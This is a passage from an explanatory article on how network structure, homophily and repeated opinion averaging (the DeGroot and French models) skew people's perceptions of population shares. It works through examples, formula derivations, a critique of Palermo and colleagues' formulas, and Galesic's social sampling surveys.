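Kooti and colleagues also ran a controlled shuffle, in which users swapped values only with others who followed a similar number of accounts. This keeps the correlation between attribute and degree but removes most of the remaining similarity between connected users. The tendency of followed accounts to be more active became much weaker on Twitter and disappeared on Digg, so it came largely from active users following other active users. The tendency of followed accounts to receive more varied links remained because it came from degree. People who follow more accounts receive more varied links,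 with a correlation of 0.90 on Twitter.

A full shuffle of the values is a stricter test for perception gaps, which average zero across repeated shuffles. A gap well outside the range those shuffles produce can't be due to a skewed distribution alone.

Lee and Jo report an analysis by Luceri and colleagues of about 50,000 Twitter users who interacted during the 2020 US presidential election. The analysis measured each user's susceptibility, meaning how often they shared links that their contacts had shown them. About 54% of users were less susceptible than their contacts on average. When Luceri and colleagues randomised the ties but kept everyone's degree, the figure rose to 67%, so the actual pattern of ties made the effect weaker than it would have been by chance. Without this comparison, the 54% figure could be mistaken for evidence that susceptible people were unusually visible.

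### Mean and median perceptions

The choice between mean and median also matters for numbers of friends. On Facebook in 2011, 92.7% of users had fewer friends than the mean among their friends and 83.6% had fewer than the median, according to figures that Lee and Jo cite. In the karate club, Kooti and colleagues counted 29 of the 34 members below the mean and 26 below the median. In both networks, most people have fewer friends than their friends do by either measure. But Lee (2025) showed in *Friendship-paradox paradox* that the two percentages can vary independently and lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how skewed the friend counts of people's contacts are.

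The median value among a person's contacts is not necessarily a better estimate of the population mean. Kooti and colleagues give an example of a heavy-tailed distribution with a mean of 6 and a median of 1.78. In such a population, someone who reported the median of many representative contacts would give a figure near 1.78, less than a third of the true mean.

For a yes-or-no trait, the median among a person's contacts is 1 if more than half have the trait and 0 if more than half lack it. Someone who takes the median therefore notices only what the majority does, which can create an error where the mean has none. If 30% of a population smokes and everyone has ten contacts, three of whom smoke, the average local perception is 0.3, which is correct. But every median is 0, so people who went by the median would conclude that nobody smokes.

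## How homophily skews each group's view

Stronger homophily skews each group's view more. Suppose half of a population smokes, everyone has the same number of contacts, and ties between people of the same kind are three times as likely as ties between a smoker and a non-smoker. Smokers then see a smoking rate of 75% among their contacts, while non-smokers see 25%. If ties between the groups are three times as likely instead, the two rates swap.

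Psychologists call overestimating how common one's own attribute is false consensus, and underestimating it false uniqueness. Everyone in the first population would show false consensus, and everyone in the second false uniqueness. Lee and colleagues note that most explanations of these errors rely on motives or habits of thought. For example, people may like to think that others share their views, or excuse a bad habit by believing that it is widespread. Such explanations can account for false consensus but not false uniqueness. An unrepresentative set of contacts can produce either error without these motives, though motives may still add to it.

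The average local perception is correct in both populations, at 50%. *Perceived Fairness in Networks* (2025), which models how people judge decisions by comparing their own outcome with their contacts', shows in one proposition that a covariance between degree and outcome shifts the average perception. A separate proposition shows that homophily widens the difference between the groups' views in proportion to (p_in − p_out)/(p_in + p_out), where p_in and p_out are the probabilities of a tie within a group and between groups. In the first population of smokers and non-smokers, this index is 0.5, the difference between 75% and 25%.

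### Seven hundred people and three hundred

The errors may not cancel when the groups differ in size. Suppose a population has 700 majority members and 300 minority members, and everyone has 10 contacts in their own group. Another 2,100 ties run between the groups, divided equally among the members of each group. This example follows Palermo and colleagues' model in *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd*.

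Each of the 2,100 cross ties links a majority member to a minority member, so the 700 majority members have 2,100/700 = 3 outside contacts each and the 300 minority members have 2,100/300 = 7 each. With their 10 contacts inside their own group, majority members have 13 contacts in total and minority members have 17.

- A majority member sees a majority share of 10/13, or 76.9%.
- A minority member sees a majority share of 7/17, or 41.2%.
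- The average local perception is 0.7 × 76.9% + 0.3 × 41.2% = 66.2%, while the true share is 70%.

Both groups show false consensus. The majority overestimates its own share of the population by 6.9 percentage points, and the minority, which sees itself as 58.8% of the population, overestimates its own by 28.8 points. The majority has 7/3 as many members as the minority, so the errors would cancel in the average only if the minority's error were 7/3 as large as the majority's, but it is more than four times as large.

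The reason lies in the cross ties. Without them, as in the earlier case of complete segregation, the average would be exactly right. Each cross tie puts a minority member among a majority member's contacts, which raises that person's perceived minority share by one divided by their degree. The same tie puts a majority member among a minority member's contacts, which lowers that person's perceived minority share by one divided by *their* degree. For n people in any network, the gap in the perceived minority share is therefore

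perception gap = (1/n) × Σ over cross ties of [1/(degree of the majority member) − 1/(degree of the minority member)]

In the example, this is 2.1 × (1/13 − 1/17) = 0.038, so the average overstates the minority by 3.8 points. If both people in every cross tie have the same degree, all the terms are zero, no matter how homophilic the network is.

Ties within a group affect the average only through people's degrees. In the next table, the 2,100 cross ties and the majority's contacts stay the same, and only the number of contacts minority members have in their own group varies.

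| In-group contacts of a minority member | Total contacts of a minority member | Majority share seen by the majority | Majority share seen by the minority | Average local perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 76.9% | 41.2% | 66.2% |
| 6 | 13 | 76.9% | 53.8% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 76.9% | 70.0% | 74.8% |

In the second row, both groups are wrong, but their errors cancel and the average is right. In the third, minority members see the population exactly as it is, so nothing offsets the majority's overestimate and the average is too high.

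More mixing may not improve the average either. If everyone keeps 10 in-group contacts and the number of cross ties doubles to 4,200, the majority makes up 62.5% of a majority member's contacts and 58.3% of a minority member's. The two groups' estimates now nearly agree, but the average has fallen to about 61%, further from the true 70%. The added ties give each minority member 7 new contacts and each majority member only 3, so the difference in their number of contacts grows.

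Palermo, Brugnoli and colleagues (2025), in *Network topology effects on the social circle polls*, also assume equal numbers of in-group contacts. Their formula gives the share of a group's contacts who belong to the other group:

share of contacts in the other group = q / [1 + (1 − q)(2f − 1)]

Here f is the group's share of the population and q is the share of all ties that run between the groups. In the example, q is 2,100/7,100, or 0.296, and the formula gives 23.1% for the majority and 41.2% for the minority, as before. For an electorate split 52 to 48, with 30% of ties running between the groups, the formula gives an average local perception of 51.6%. The error is small because the groups are nearly equal in size and so have nearly equal degrees. Palermo, Brugnoli and colleagues acknowledge that equal numbers of in-group contacts may be unrealistic, but defend the assumption as a reasonable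 starting point when little is known about the network.

### A growing network with adjustable homophily

Instead of fixing the number of contacts, a model can let it emerge as people form ties. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, built such a model, which Lee and colleagues then used to study perceptions. People join the network one at a time, and each newcomer forms a fixed number of ties with people already there. The probability of choosing a particular person is proportional to

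- h × that person's degree, if the two belong to the same group
- (1 − h) × that person's degree, if they belong to different groups

The homophily parameter h runs from 0, where people form ties only with the other group, to 1, where they form ties only with their own. At 0.5, group membership makes no difference. At 0.8, a newcomer is four times as likely to choose a member of their own group as an equally well-connected member of the other group. Newcomers also prefer well-connected people, a tendency known as preferential attachment, which gives a few people a very large number of ties.

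Lee and colleagues measure a person's perception bias as the minority's share of that person's contacts divided by the minority's share of the population, f. A bias of 1 means an accurate view, and the largest possible value is 1/f. For a group, they pool all members' contacts before calculating the share, so members with more contacts have more weight. Lee and Jo restate the group measure as a plain average over members.

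Both groups' views can be calculated from c, the minority's share of all contacts when each tie counts once for each person in it. A minority newcomer's tie goes to another minority member with probability a, and a majority newcomer's tie goes to a minority member with probability b:

a = hc / [hc + (1 − h)(1 − c)]

b = (1 − h)c / [(1 − h)c + h(1 − c)]

Every new tie adds one contact for the newcomer and one for the person chosen. In a large network, c must therefore satisfy

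2c = f(1 + a) + (1 − f)b

The minority then sees a minority share of fa/c, and the majority sees (c − fa)/(1 − c). Dividing each share by f gives that group's bias. For a 20% minority, the equations give the following results.

| Homophily h | Minority's share of all contacts | Minority share seen by the minority (bias) | Minority share seen by the majority (bias) | Average, weighted by group size |
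|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% (0) | 100% (5) | 80% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 7% (0.4) | 64% (3.2) | 53% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% (1) | 20% (1) | 20% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 54% (2.7) | 9% (0.4) | 18% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% (5) | 0% (0) | 20% |

Both groups overestimate their own size when homophily (h) is above 0.5 and underestimate it when h is below 0.5. When the minority makes up 20% of the population, its estimate of its own size is off by 34 points at h = 0.8, but the average estimate is off by only 2. At h = 0.2, the minority's estimate is off by 13 points, while the average estimate of the minority's size is more than half the population.

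The last column gives one pooled figure for each group, so it doesn't show differences among the group's members. Lee and colleagues found that views vary most among people with few contacts. Someone with a single contact can only see a minority share of 0% or 100%.

Lee and colleagues also found that a smaller minority overestimates its own size more in a homophilic network, but this result depends partly on measuring bias as the ratio of perceived to true size. At h = 0.8, a minority of 10% sees itself as 33% of the population, a bias of 3.3, while a minority of 40% sees itself as 74%, a bias of 1.9. In percentage points, the larger minority makes the larger error, 34 points against 23. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) uses Lee and colleagues' formulas but measures misperception as a difference, the true majority share minus the perceived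 one, so it can rank the same errors in the opposite order.

### Which group ends up with more contacts

The 700/300 example and the growing network are both homophilic, but their averages err in opposite directions. In the example, minority members have more contacts than majority members, so the average overstates the minority. In the growing network at h = 0.8, minority members have fewer, so the average understates the minority.

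Karimi and colleagues attribute the minority's disadvantage in the growing network to competition for newcomers. When h = 0.8 and the minority is 20% of the population, majority newcomers form fewer than 5% of their ties with the minority. Minority newcomers prefer their own group four to one, but they still form 56% of their ties with the majority because it is larger and includes more of the popular people. The disadvantage is greatest at about this level of homophily. It disappears at h = 1, where the groups no longer compete and each group's share of contacts equals its share of the population.

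When people tend to form ties with the other group (heterophily), the minority benefits instead. Many majority newcomers choose among a small number of minority members, who become very popular. At h = 0, every tie connects a minority member to a majority member, so a minority of any size has half of all contacts.

Karimi and colleagues found that the larger group in this kind of network has the higher average degree only between h = 0.5 and h = 1. In *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Palermo and colleagues write that the larger group always has the higher average degree, arguing that majority members tend to arrive earlier and so have more time to accumulate ties. But at h = 0.5 the averages are equal, even though a majority member is still more likely to arrive first.

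In a homophilic population, the average can overstate or understate the minority, depending on how people form ties. If everyone has time for the same total number of contacts, neither group has more per person. If people keep a fixed number of contacts in their own group and add outsiders, members of the smaller group end up with more on average. If newcomers favour their own group and popular people, members of the larger group do. The groups may also differ in how many ties their members seek, and Karimi and colleagues show that a minority can raise its degrees (the number of ties each member has) by forming more.

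Real networks differ in the same way. Karimi and colleagues examined a Brazilian network of sexual contacts between 6,624 sex workers and 10,106 buyers. All 39,044 ties run between the two groups. Sex workers make up 40% of the network and average 5.9 contacts each, compared with 3.9 for buyers. Buyers, the other 60%, have only sex workers as contacts, while sex workers have none, so the average local perception of the sex workers' share is 60%. This shows how far complete heterophily can push the average from the true share, although nobody who knows what the ties mean would use it as a population estimate.

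Karimi and colleagues again found the minority overrepresented among the best-connected people in a Swedish dating network, which was also strongly heterophilic. In a network of computer scientists, women made up about 23% of the authors and were slightly underrepresented among the best-connected. The most homophilic of the four networks linked physics papers by citation, and the smaller of its two subfields was heavily underrepresented among the best-connected papers.

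The two groups can also differ in homophily. On GitHub, a site where programmers collaborate, Lee and colleagues estimated h at 0.69 for women, who were about 6% of the users, and 0.54 for men. A model with one value of h for both groups poorly estimated the share of women among women's contacts. With a separate value for each group, the model closely matched both groups' contacts in all six networks studied. These figures describe only whom people are tied to. Lee and colleagues examined what people believe separately, in a survey in three countries.

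## What repeated averaging converges to

People see their contacts' habits and also hear their opinions, and those contacts have been listening to other people. In the population of 700 majority and 300 minority members, a majority member who sees a majority share of 76.9% may hear lower estimates from minority friends and lower their own, while those friends raise theirs. If everyone keeps doing this, their estimates usually converge to a single value, which can be calculated in advance with simple arithmetic.

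### The averaging rule

In 1956, the social psychologist John French proposed a model in which each person repeatedly adopts the mean of their own opinion and the opinions they hear. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), he wanted to measure social power, a person's ability to move the opinion of a whole group. French stated conditions for agreement without proving them, and the mathematician Frank Harary later corrected and proved them. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a more general rule that lets people give some opinions more weight than others. He wanted experts who assigned different probabilities to the same events to settle on one set of probabilities without anyone having to collect all their views.

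The simplest case gives all of a person's contacts equal weight and the person's own last figure none. If xᵢ(t) is person i's figure after t rounds, then

xᵢ(t + 1) = (1/kᵢ) × the sum of xⱼ(t) over i's contacts j

Palermo and colleagues use this rule to model how people perceive a trait of the population. Each person starts with their own value for the trait, 1 or 0. After one round, each person's figure is the local perception described in earlier sections. After two rounds, it also reflects the contacts of their contacts, and each further round reaches one step further into the network.

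In the six-person network, with A and E as the smokers, the first rounds go as follows.

| Round | A | B and C | D | E | F | Average of the six | Degree-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 0.536 | 0.5 |
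| 4 | 0.547 | 0.453 | 0.406 | 0.516 | 0.563 | 0.490 | 0.5 |

By the fourth round, everyone's opinion is within 0.1 of 0.5. The ordinary average alternates above and below 0.5 by smaller and smaller amounts, while the degree-weighted mean stays at 0.5 throughout.

### Why the degree-weighted mean stays fixed

Multiply each person's new figure by their degree. This cancels the division by kᵢ in the rule and leaves the plain sum of their contacts' old figures:

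kᵢ × xᵢ(t + 1) = the sum of xⱼ(t) over i's contacts j

Now add this up over everyone. On the right-hand side, person j's old figure appears once for each of j's contacts, or kⱼ times in all. Therefore

Σkᵢxᵢ(t + 1) = Σkⱼxⱼ(t)

The sum of degree times opinion is the same after every round. If everyone eventually holds the same figure c, the sum equals c × Σk, and it must still equal its starting value. So

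c = Σkx(0) / Σk

This is the degree-weighted mean of the starting opinions. For the six people it is (4 + 2)/12, or 0.5.

A person's influence weight, the share of the consensus value that comes from their starting opinion, is therefore their degree divided by the sum of all degrees. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, credit this result to DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003). A's influence weight is 4/12, down from 2.5/6 in the first round, when A's weight was higher because D had nobody else to look at. As the rounds go on, D's figure matters less, so A's effect on it matters less too.

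The error arises because people count the same information more than once. A's smoking reaches B directly in the first round, then again through C in the second, and A's own attribute comes back to A through all four contacts. Golub and Jackson note that people who follow the rule don't adjust for this repetition. A bare percentage doesn't show whose habits it already includes. If the six instead passed on a list of names with each person's smoking status, everyone would have the complete list after three rounds, since no two of them are more than three ties apart, and could work out the true share of one third.

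### When people reach agreement

The proof gives the consensus value only if there is a consensus. Two conditions guarantee one when people ignore their own last figure.

Repeated averaging brings everyone to the same value only if the network is connected, so that a chain of ties joins any two people. Otherwise each separate part settles on its own value. The network must also not be bipartite, meaning split into two sets with ties only between them. In Golub and Jackson's simplest example, two people who listen only to each other swap opinions forever. The Brazilian network of sex workers and buyers has the same structure. If everyone based their first estimate only on their own role, each side would adopt the other's figure in every round, and the average estimate of the sex workers' share would keep alternating between 40% and 60%. The degree-weighted mean would stay at 50%, and no one's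 estimate would ever equal it.

When both conditions hold, everyone's figure eventually includes some of every starting opinion. In the six-person network, this first happens in round six. From then on, the gap between the highest and lowest figures shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every six rounds, so it goes to zero. This is possible because the triangle of A, B and C prevents the network from being bipartite.

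In a connected network, endless swapping is also impossible if at least one person gives some weight to their own last figure. If everyone gives themselves the same weight, say 30%, the consensus value doesn't change, because the sum of degree times opinion stays fixed. Unequal self-weights do change it, because a person with k contacts and self-weight w has influence in proportion to k/(1 − w), so people who are slow to change their minds count for more.

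In French's model, each person counts themselves as one more contact, so self-weights are unequal and influence is proportional to degree plus one. The tutorial gives the example of three people in a line, whose influence weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Without self-weights, they would never agree, because the middle person and the outer two would keep swapping figures. For the six-person network, French's rule gives (5 + 3)/18, or 0.444. This is closer to the true value of 0.333 than 0.5 is, because adding one to everyone's degree makes their influence more equal.

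If only one person in a connected network never changes their figure, everyone else ends up agreeing with that person, even if that person has few contacts. If that person had taken their figure from the census, the whole population would end up at the true share. If two people hold fixed but different figures, the network can't reach agreement. In the tutorial's example, someone who listens equally to both ends up halfway between them.

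Influence is harder to determine when people listen to others who don't listen back, as followers often do on Twitter. Golub and Jackson describe a network of three people. The first listens equally to the other two, the second listens only to the first, and the third listens only to the second. Their influence weights are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. The first person has one listener and the second has two, but they are equally influential because the first has the second's full attention. Counting followers is therefore not enough to find the consensus value in such a network.

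### Two groups

Palermo and colleagues model repeated averaging in a population of two groups. They use a mean-field approximation, in which all members of a group have the same expected perception. Their scores run from −1 to +1, but the calculation works the same way with shares.

Let u be the majority's share of the population as majority members perceive it, and v the same share as minority members perceive it. Let q₁ be the proportion of majority members' contacts who belong to the minority, and q₂ the proportion of minority members' contacts who belong to the majority. Then

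u(t + 1) = (1 − q₁) × u(t) + q₁ × v(t)

v(t + 1) = q₂ × u(t) + (1 − q₂) × v(t)

At the start, people know only their own attribute, so u is 1 and v is 0.

To find where the two figures meet, let D₁ and D₂ be the total degrees of the groups and X the number of ties between them. D₁q₁ and D₂q₂ both equal X, since each cross tie gives each group one outside contact. Multiplying the first equation by D₁ and the second by D₂ gives

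D₁u(t + 1) = D₁u(t) − X × [u(t) − v(t)]

D₂v(t + 1) = D₂v(t) + X × [u(t) − v(t)]

What the majority's total loses in a round, the minority's total gains, so D₁u + D₂v stays fixed. It starts at D₁ and ends at (D₁ + D₂) times the consensus value. If E₁ and E₂ are the numbers of ties inside the groups, then

consensus value = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂) = (2E₁ + X) / [2 × (E₁ + E₂ + X)]

The population ends up perceiving a group's share of all contacts as its share of all people.

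In the 700/300 example, the majority has 3,500 internal ties, the minority has 1,500, and 2,100 ties run between them. The majority's total degree is 9,100 out of 14,200, so the consensus value is 64.1%, while the true share is 70%.

| Round | Majority share perceived by the majority | Majority share perceived by the minority | Average of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 76.9% | 41.2% | 66.2% |
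| 2 | 68.7% | 55.9% | 64.8% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| 5 | 64.3% | 63.7% | 64.1% |

In this example, conversation removes most of the error in individual views but makes the average less accurate. After one round, the typical person is wrong by 13.5 points, because the minority is so far off. At the end, everyone is wrong by 5.9 points in the same direction, so their errors cannot cancel in the average as they partly did after the first round.

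In the six-person network, conversation had the opposite effect on the average, lowering it from 0.625 towards the true 0.333. The recurrences explain when each happens. The average after t rounds has a perception gap of

gap after t rounds = final gap × [1 − (1 − q₁ − q₂)ᵗ]

After one round, the gap between the average opinion and the true population value is the final gap multiplied by q₁ + q₂. When most ties are within groups, q₁ + q₂ is below 1 and the gap grows over later rounds. When most ties are between groups, q₁ + q₂ is above 1, so the first round overshoots the final gap and later rounds bring the average part of the way back toward the true value.

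The growing network with a 20% minority shows both patterns. Its consensus value is the minority's share of all contacts, which was 41% at a homophily parameter of 0.2 and 16% at 0.8. Repeated averaging would therefore move the average estimate of the minority's size closer to the true 20% in the first case, from 53% to 41%, but further from it in the second, from 18% to 16%.

The end point also follows from the two groups' first-round figures alone, without any other knowledge of the network:

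consensus value = v(1) / [1 − u(1) + v(1)]

With 76.9% and 41.2%, this again gives 64.1%. Palermo and colleagues used this form to compare the model with survey answers because respondents can report on their own contacts but not on the whole network.

### How long agreement takes

Subtracting one recurrence from the other shows how quickly the groups approach each other:

u(t + 1) − v(t + 1) = (1 − q₁ − q₂) × [u(t) − v(t)]

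In the 700/300 example, q₁ is 0.231 and q₂ is 0.412, so the difference shrinks to 0.357 of its previous size in each round. It falls below one percentage point in the fifth round.

Strong homophily makes convergence much slower. If only 105 ties run between the groups instead of 2,100, the factor becomes 0.951, and the groups need 93 rounds to come within a point of each other. After ten rounds, the majority puts its own share at 88%, while the minority puts the majority's share at 27%. The average across everyone is 69.8%, almost exactly right, so a pollster who looked only at the average would miss the disagreement between the groups.

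Golub and Jackson (2012), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, proved a general result about speed for any number of groups. They measure homophily by a number h, the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records what fraction of each group's ties go to each group. With two groups, h is exactly 1 − q₁ − q₂. In large random networks where people have enough contacts, the number of rounds needed is, to within a factor of two,

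log(n) / log(1/h)

The population size n matters because Golub and Jackson require opinions to get closer to agreement in larger populations, where each person has less influence. The number of contacts per person does not matter. If everyone in the 700/300 population had twice as many contacts in each group, q₁, q₂ and every row of the table would stay the same.

Their analysis also supports treating a group as a unit. When each person has many contacts, members of the same group hold nearly the same estimate after one round, because they average over similar mixes of people. The remaining disagreement is between the groups. Golub and Jackson had already derived the two-group result for opinions in general, including the weights by total degree and the constant rate at which the difference shrinks. Palermo and colleagues apply it to people's perceptions of their own population.

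As an example of slow convergence, Golub and Jackson cite polls on whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. In October 2004, 47% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats believed it did. In March 2006 the figures were 41% and 7%, so the gap between the parties had shrunk by only four points. Homophily could produce this pattern, but so could different news sources or an unwillingness to give up a belief that supports one's party, and two polls aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

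People may also never agree, because they may keep giving weight to their starting opinions. Suppose that in every round, everyone in the 700/300 population gives half the weight to their own attribute and half to their contacts' latest estimates. The majority's estimate then settles at 86%, the minority's at 25%, and the overall average at 67.7%. Both groups keep a strong false consensus, yet the average is closer to the true 70% than the 64.1% that full agreement would produce.

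### Connectivity, group size and mixing

The consensus value is a degree-weighted mean, so it overweights a group only if its members have more contacts on average than other people. Palermo and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen.

If the groups are equally large but one is better connected internally, the population overestimates that group. The population also overestimates the minority when the groups differ in size but have equal numbers of in-group contacts, as in the 700/300 example.

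The next table compares two populations in which more mixing has opposite effects. The first has two equal groups of 500, with 5 in-group contacts per member in one group and 10 in the other. The second is the 700/300 population, where everyone has 10 in-group contacts.

| Ties between the groups | Consensus on the less connected of two equal groups (true share 50%) | Consensus on the larger of two unequal groups (true share 70%) |
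|---|---|---|
| 105 | 33.8% | 69.6% |
| 2,100 | 39.3% | 64.1% |
| 4,200 | 42.1% | 60.9% |

In both columns, each cross tie adds one contact to each group's total, so adding cross ties always brings the ratio of the two totals closer to 1 and the consensus value closer to 50%. The true value is 50% only when the groups are equal in size, so with unequal groups every additional cross tie moves the consensus further from the true value.

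Real populations may combine both differences. If minority members in the 700/300 population have only 6 in-group contacts each, adding cross ties first reduces the overestimate and then produces an underestimate. The consensus value is 78.9% with 105 cross ties, matches the true 70% with 2,100, and falls to 65.1% with 4,200.

Palermo and colleagues conclude that promoting ties between groups could reduce false collective beliefs. For the average, this conflicts with their own result for groups of unequal size, but it is more convincing for individuals. After ten rounds with 105 ties between groups, majority members are wrong by 18 points and minority members by 43. With 2,100 ties, both are wrong by about 6. Whether mixing helps therefore depends on whether one cares about the accuracy of the average or how badly each group misjudges the other.

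### Problems in the published formulas

Two of Palermo and colleagues' formulas are inconsistent by a factor of two. They define p as the probability of a tie between two people from different groups, so a member of one group should have an average number of outside contacts equal to p times the size of the other group. Their calculation and their general formula for the consensus value use twice that number, but their formula for groups with equal numbers of in-group contacts does not.

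A fresh derivation settles which is right under this definition of p. Let f be a group's true share of n people, and let everyone have k in-group contacts. The groups then share pf(1 − f)n² cross ties, and the group's total degree is fnk plus that number. Writing s for np/k,

consensus value = [f + f(1 − f)s] / [1 + 2f(1 − f)s]

In the 700/300 population, 2,100 of the 210,000 possible cross ties exist, so p is 0.01 and s is 1. The consensus value is (0.7 + 0.21)/1.42, or 64.1%, and the formula for equal in-group contacts gives the same result. The general formula, as printed, gives 60.9%, which is the value for a population with twice as many cross ties. One of the paper's equations in edge counts has the same error. The version that uses the groups' first-round figures is correct, so the error does not affect the paper's comparison with surveys or change the direction of any of the effects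 above.

One of their simulations illustrates the size of the bias but can't show which version their program used. It has 100 people in two equal groups, whose members average 5 and 10 in-group contacts, and p is 0.01. After 30 rounds, the average score was −0.26, which means people put the less connected group at 37% of the population instead of the true 50%. The general formula predicts −0.29 (35%), and the version without the doubling predicts −0.31 (34%). Chance can account for either difference, because the number of ties inside each group varies from one random network to the next, enough to move the final share by about 2 percentage points in a network this small.

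Palermo and colleagues also repeated their simulations with a second algorithm, label propagation, and found the same end values. This adds little as a check on the first algorithm, because their formula for label propagation multiplies the starting attributes by the averaging matrix once per round. That is the DeGroot rule, so the two methods should agree in every round.

Their second mean-field calculation groups people by degree instead of by attribute and assumes no degree correlation, so everyone's contacts have the same mix of degrees. Each person is then expected to see the degree-weighted mean in the first round, and the process ends there. Few real networks meet this assumption, and the earlier example of 16 people showed how far what people see in the first round can be from the degree-weighted mean when degrees are correlated. The end value is still exact, because the proof that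 the degree-weighted mean stays fixed holds regardless of who is tied to whom.

The same is true of the two-group formula in edge counts. The mean-field approximation can give the wrong average for intermediate rounds, but it converges to the correct limit. For the six-person network, it predicts an average of 0.556 after one round, while the actual average is 0.625, but it still converges to the correct value of 0.5.

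Palermo and colleagues applied their model to the 34-member karate club that split in two after a conflict between its administrator and its instructor. They report that the two-group formula failed to predict the final perception, and they attribute the failure to a correlation between members' degrees and the side they took. This finding is puzzling because the formula depends only on each group's total degree, which already includes any such correlation.

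NetworkX's *karate club*, a script for a widely used network analysis library, lists the club's ties, and its *karate_club_graph* labels each member with the club they joined after the split. Each side had 17 members. The instructor's side has 35 internal ties and the administrator's side has 32, with 11 ties between them. The total degrees are therefore 81 and 75, so the consensus value for the instructor's side is 81/156, or 51.9%, compared with a true share of 50%. The average local perception is 51.1%.

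Uncertainties in the data barely affect these figures. According to Netzschleuder's *Zachary Karate Club*, an entry in an online catalogue of networks, the network has versions with 77 and 78 ties because of an ambiguous typo in the original study. Removing any single tie from the 78-tie version leaves the consensus value between 51.3% and 52.6%. One member had leaned towards the administrator but joined the instructor's club. Counting that member on the administrator's side changes the true share to 47.1% and the consensus value to 48.7%, so the gap between them stays nearly the same.

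The doubled cross ties do not explain the reported failure either, since they would lower the prediction only from 51.9% to 51.7%. With the club's actual tie counts, the formula must give the value that repeated averaging reaches, so the discrepancy probably comes from the numbers entered into it. The club is also a weak test of how far a network can distort perception, because its two sides were the same size and almost equally well connected.

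## Surveys that test the network explanation

The models so far calculate what people would believe if they judged the population by their contacts and by each other's estimates. To test whether people do this, psychologists have asked the same respondents about themselves, their contacts and the whole country.

### Recalling one's contacts

In *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments*, Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2012) proposed the social sampling model, in which people answer questions about the population by recalling the people they know and then evening out the result.

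Researchers tested the network explanation on a representative national sample in the Netherlands. In the first round, 1,646 people placed themselves on ten seven-level scales for characteristics such as income, health problems and number of friends. They also estimated what percentage of Dutch adults belonged at each level. Three months later, 1,416 people estimated the same percentages for their own contacts, meaning adults they had met face to face at least twice that year.

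With m levels and a smoothing parameter s between 0 and 1, the model is

estimated share of the population = s × share among contacts + (1 − s)/m

If s is 0.5, someone who finds 10% of their contacts at the lowest of seven income levels will estimate that 12.1% of the population is at that level. Galesic and colleagues suggest that people may smooth their estimates because their memory is noisy, because they know that their friends resemble them and deliberately adjust, or because they start by assuming that all levels are equally common.

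Averaging the formula over the whole population, with the same s for everybody, separates the network's contribution from the rest:

error of the average estimate = s × perception gap + (1 − s) × (1/m − true share)

The smoothing term remains even if everyone's contacts are perfectly representative. Smoothing can shrink differences in belief between groups, such as rich and poor people, but it can't create them.

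The Dutch answers suggest that most of the error in the average estimates did not come from the network. For all ten characteristics, the average report about contacts was closer to the true distribution than the average population estimate was. For conflicts with a partner, the typical error per level was 3 percentage points in the reports about contacts and 13 in the population estimates. For health problems, the errors were 8.2 and 17.3.

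Galesic and colleagues take this closeness as evidence that people describe their contacts accurately. But accurate reports average out to the truth only if the characteristic is unrelated to people's visibility weights. Number of friends should violate this condition because of the friendship paradox, yet the average report about contacts was off by only 2.5 points per level. An error that small is compatible with a modest paradox, but people may also not know how many friends their friends have.

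Differences between groups give clearer evidence of the network's effect. For most characteristics on which the majority were doing well, people who were badly off overestimated hardship more than others did. For wealth, personal income and number of dates, where most people were near the bottom, better-off people made errors at least as large as those of worse-off people. A model in which everyone knows the true national picture and reports it with some noise predicts no such difference. The social sampling model fitted the estimates better than this model did on all ten characteristics for worse-off people and on seven for better-off people.

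### How the sampling might work

*A Sampling Model of Social Judgment* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2018) proposes mental steps behind the smoothing, which the 2012 formula doesn't describe. In its example, 60% of voters are red and the rest are blue, and 72% of a red voter's contacts are red. She knows that her friends resemble her, so she sets aside the tenth of her contacts who are most like her, all of them red. That leaves 62 red contacts out of 90, or 69%. She then recalls only nine in ten of these red contacts and answers 62%. A blue voter, whose contacts are 42% red, sets aside some blue ones and ends up at 42%.

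Red voters therefore give a higher figure for red than blue voters do. Galesic and colleagues define false consensus by this comparison between groups, while Lee and colleagues compare each group's answer with the true share. With weaker homophily, a red voter's contacts are 63% red and a blue voter's are 56%. The same steps then give answers of 53% for red voters and 56% for blue voters, which is false uniqueness. In the example with stronger homophily, the two groups' contacts average exactly 60% red but their answers average 54%, so the six-point error comes entirely from imperfect recall.

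If people forget some members of whichever group they are asked about, the wording of a question should affect their estimates. In a test with 104 Americans, Galesic and colleagues randomly varied whether people estimated the share with a trait, the share without it, or both. False consensus was largest when people estimated the size of the group they did not belong to, and smallest when they estimated the size of their own. Because the wording was random, the wording people saw can't have depended on who they knew.

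In another test, fifty Americans and fifty Germans answered questions about ten yes-or-no traits with different levels of homophily. False consensus tended to be stronger for the more homophilic traits, with correlations of 0.50 in the United States and 0.61 in Germany. With only ten traits per country, though, the usual 95% confidence intervals both include zero, running from about −0.2 to 0.9 for the United States and from just below 0 to 0.9 for Germany.

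In the strictest test, Galesic and colleagues returned to the Dutch data and ran the same memory process twice, once on each person's reported contacts and once on the true population distribution, which is the same for everyone. The contact-based version correctly predicted how better-off and worse-off people's estimates would differ for all ten characteristics, while the population-based version was wrong for eight. For the better-off group, the typical error was 3.5 points with the contact-based version and 5.1 with the population-based one.

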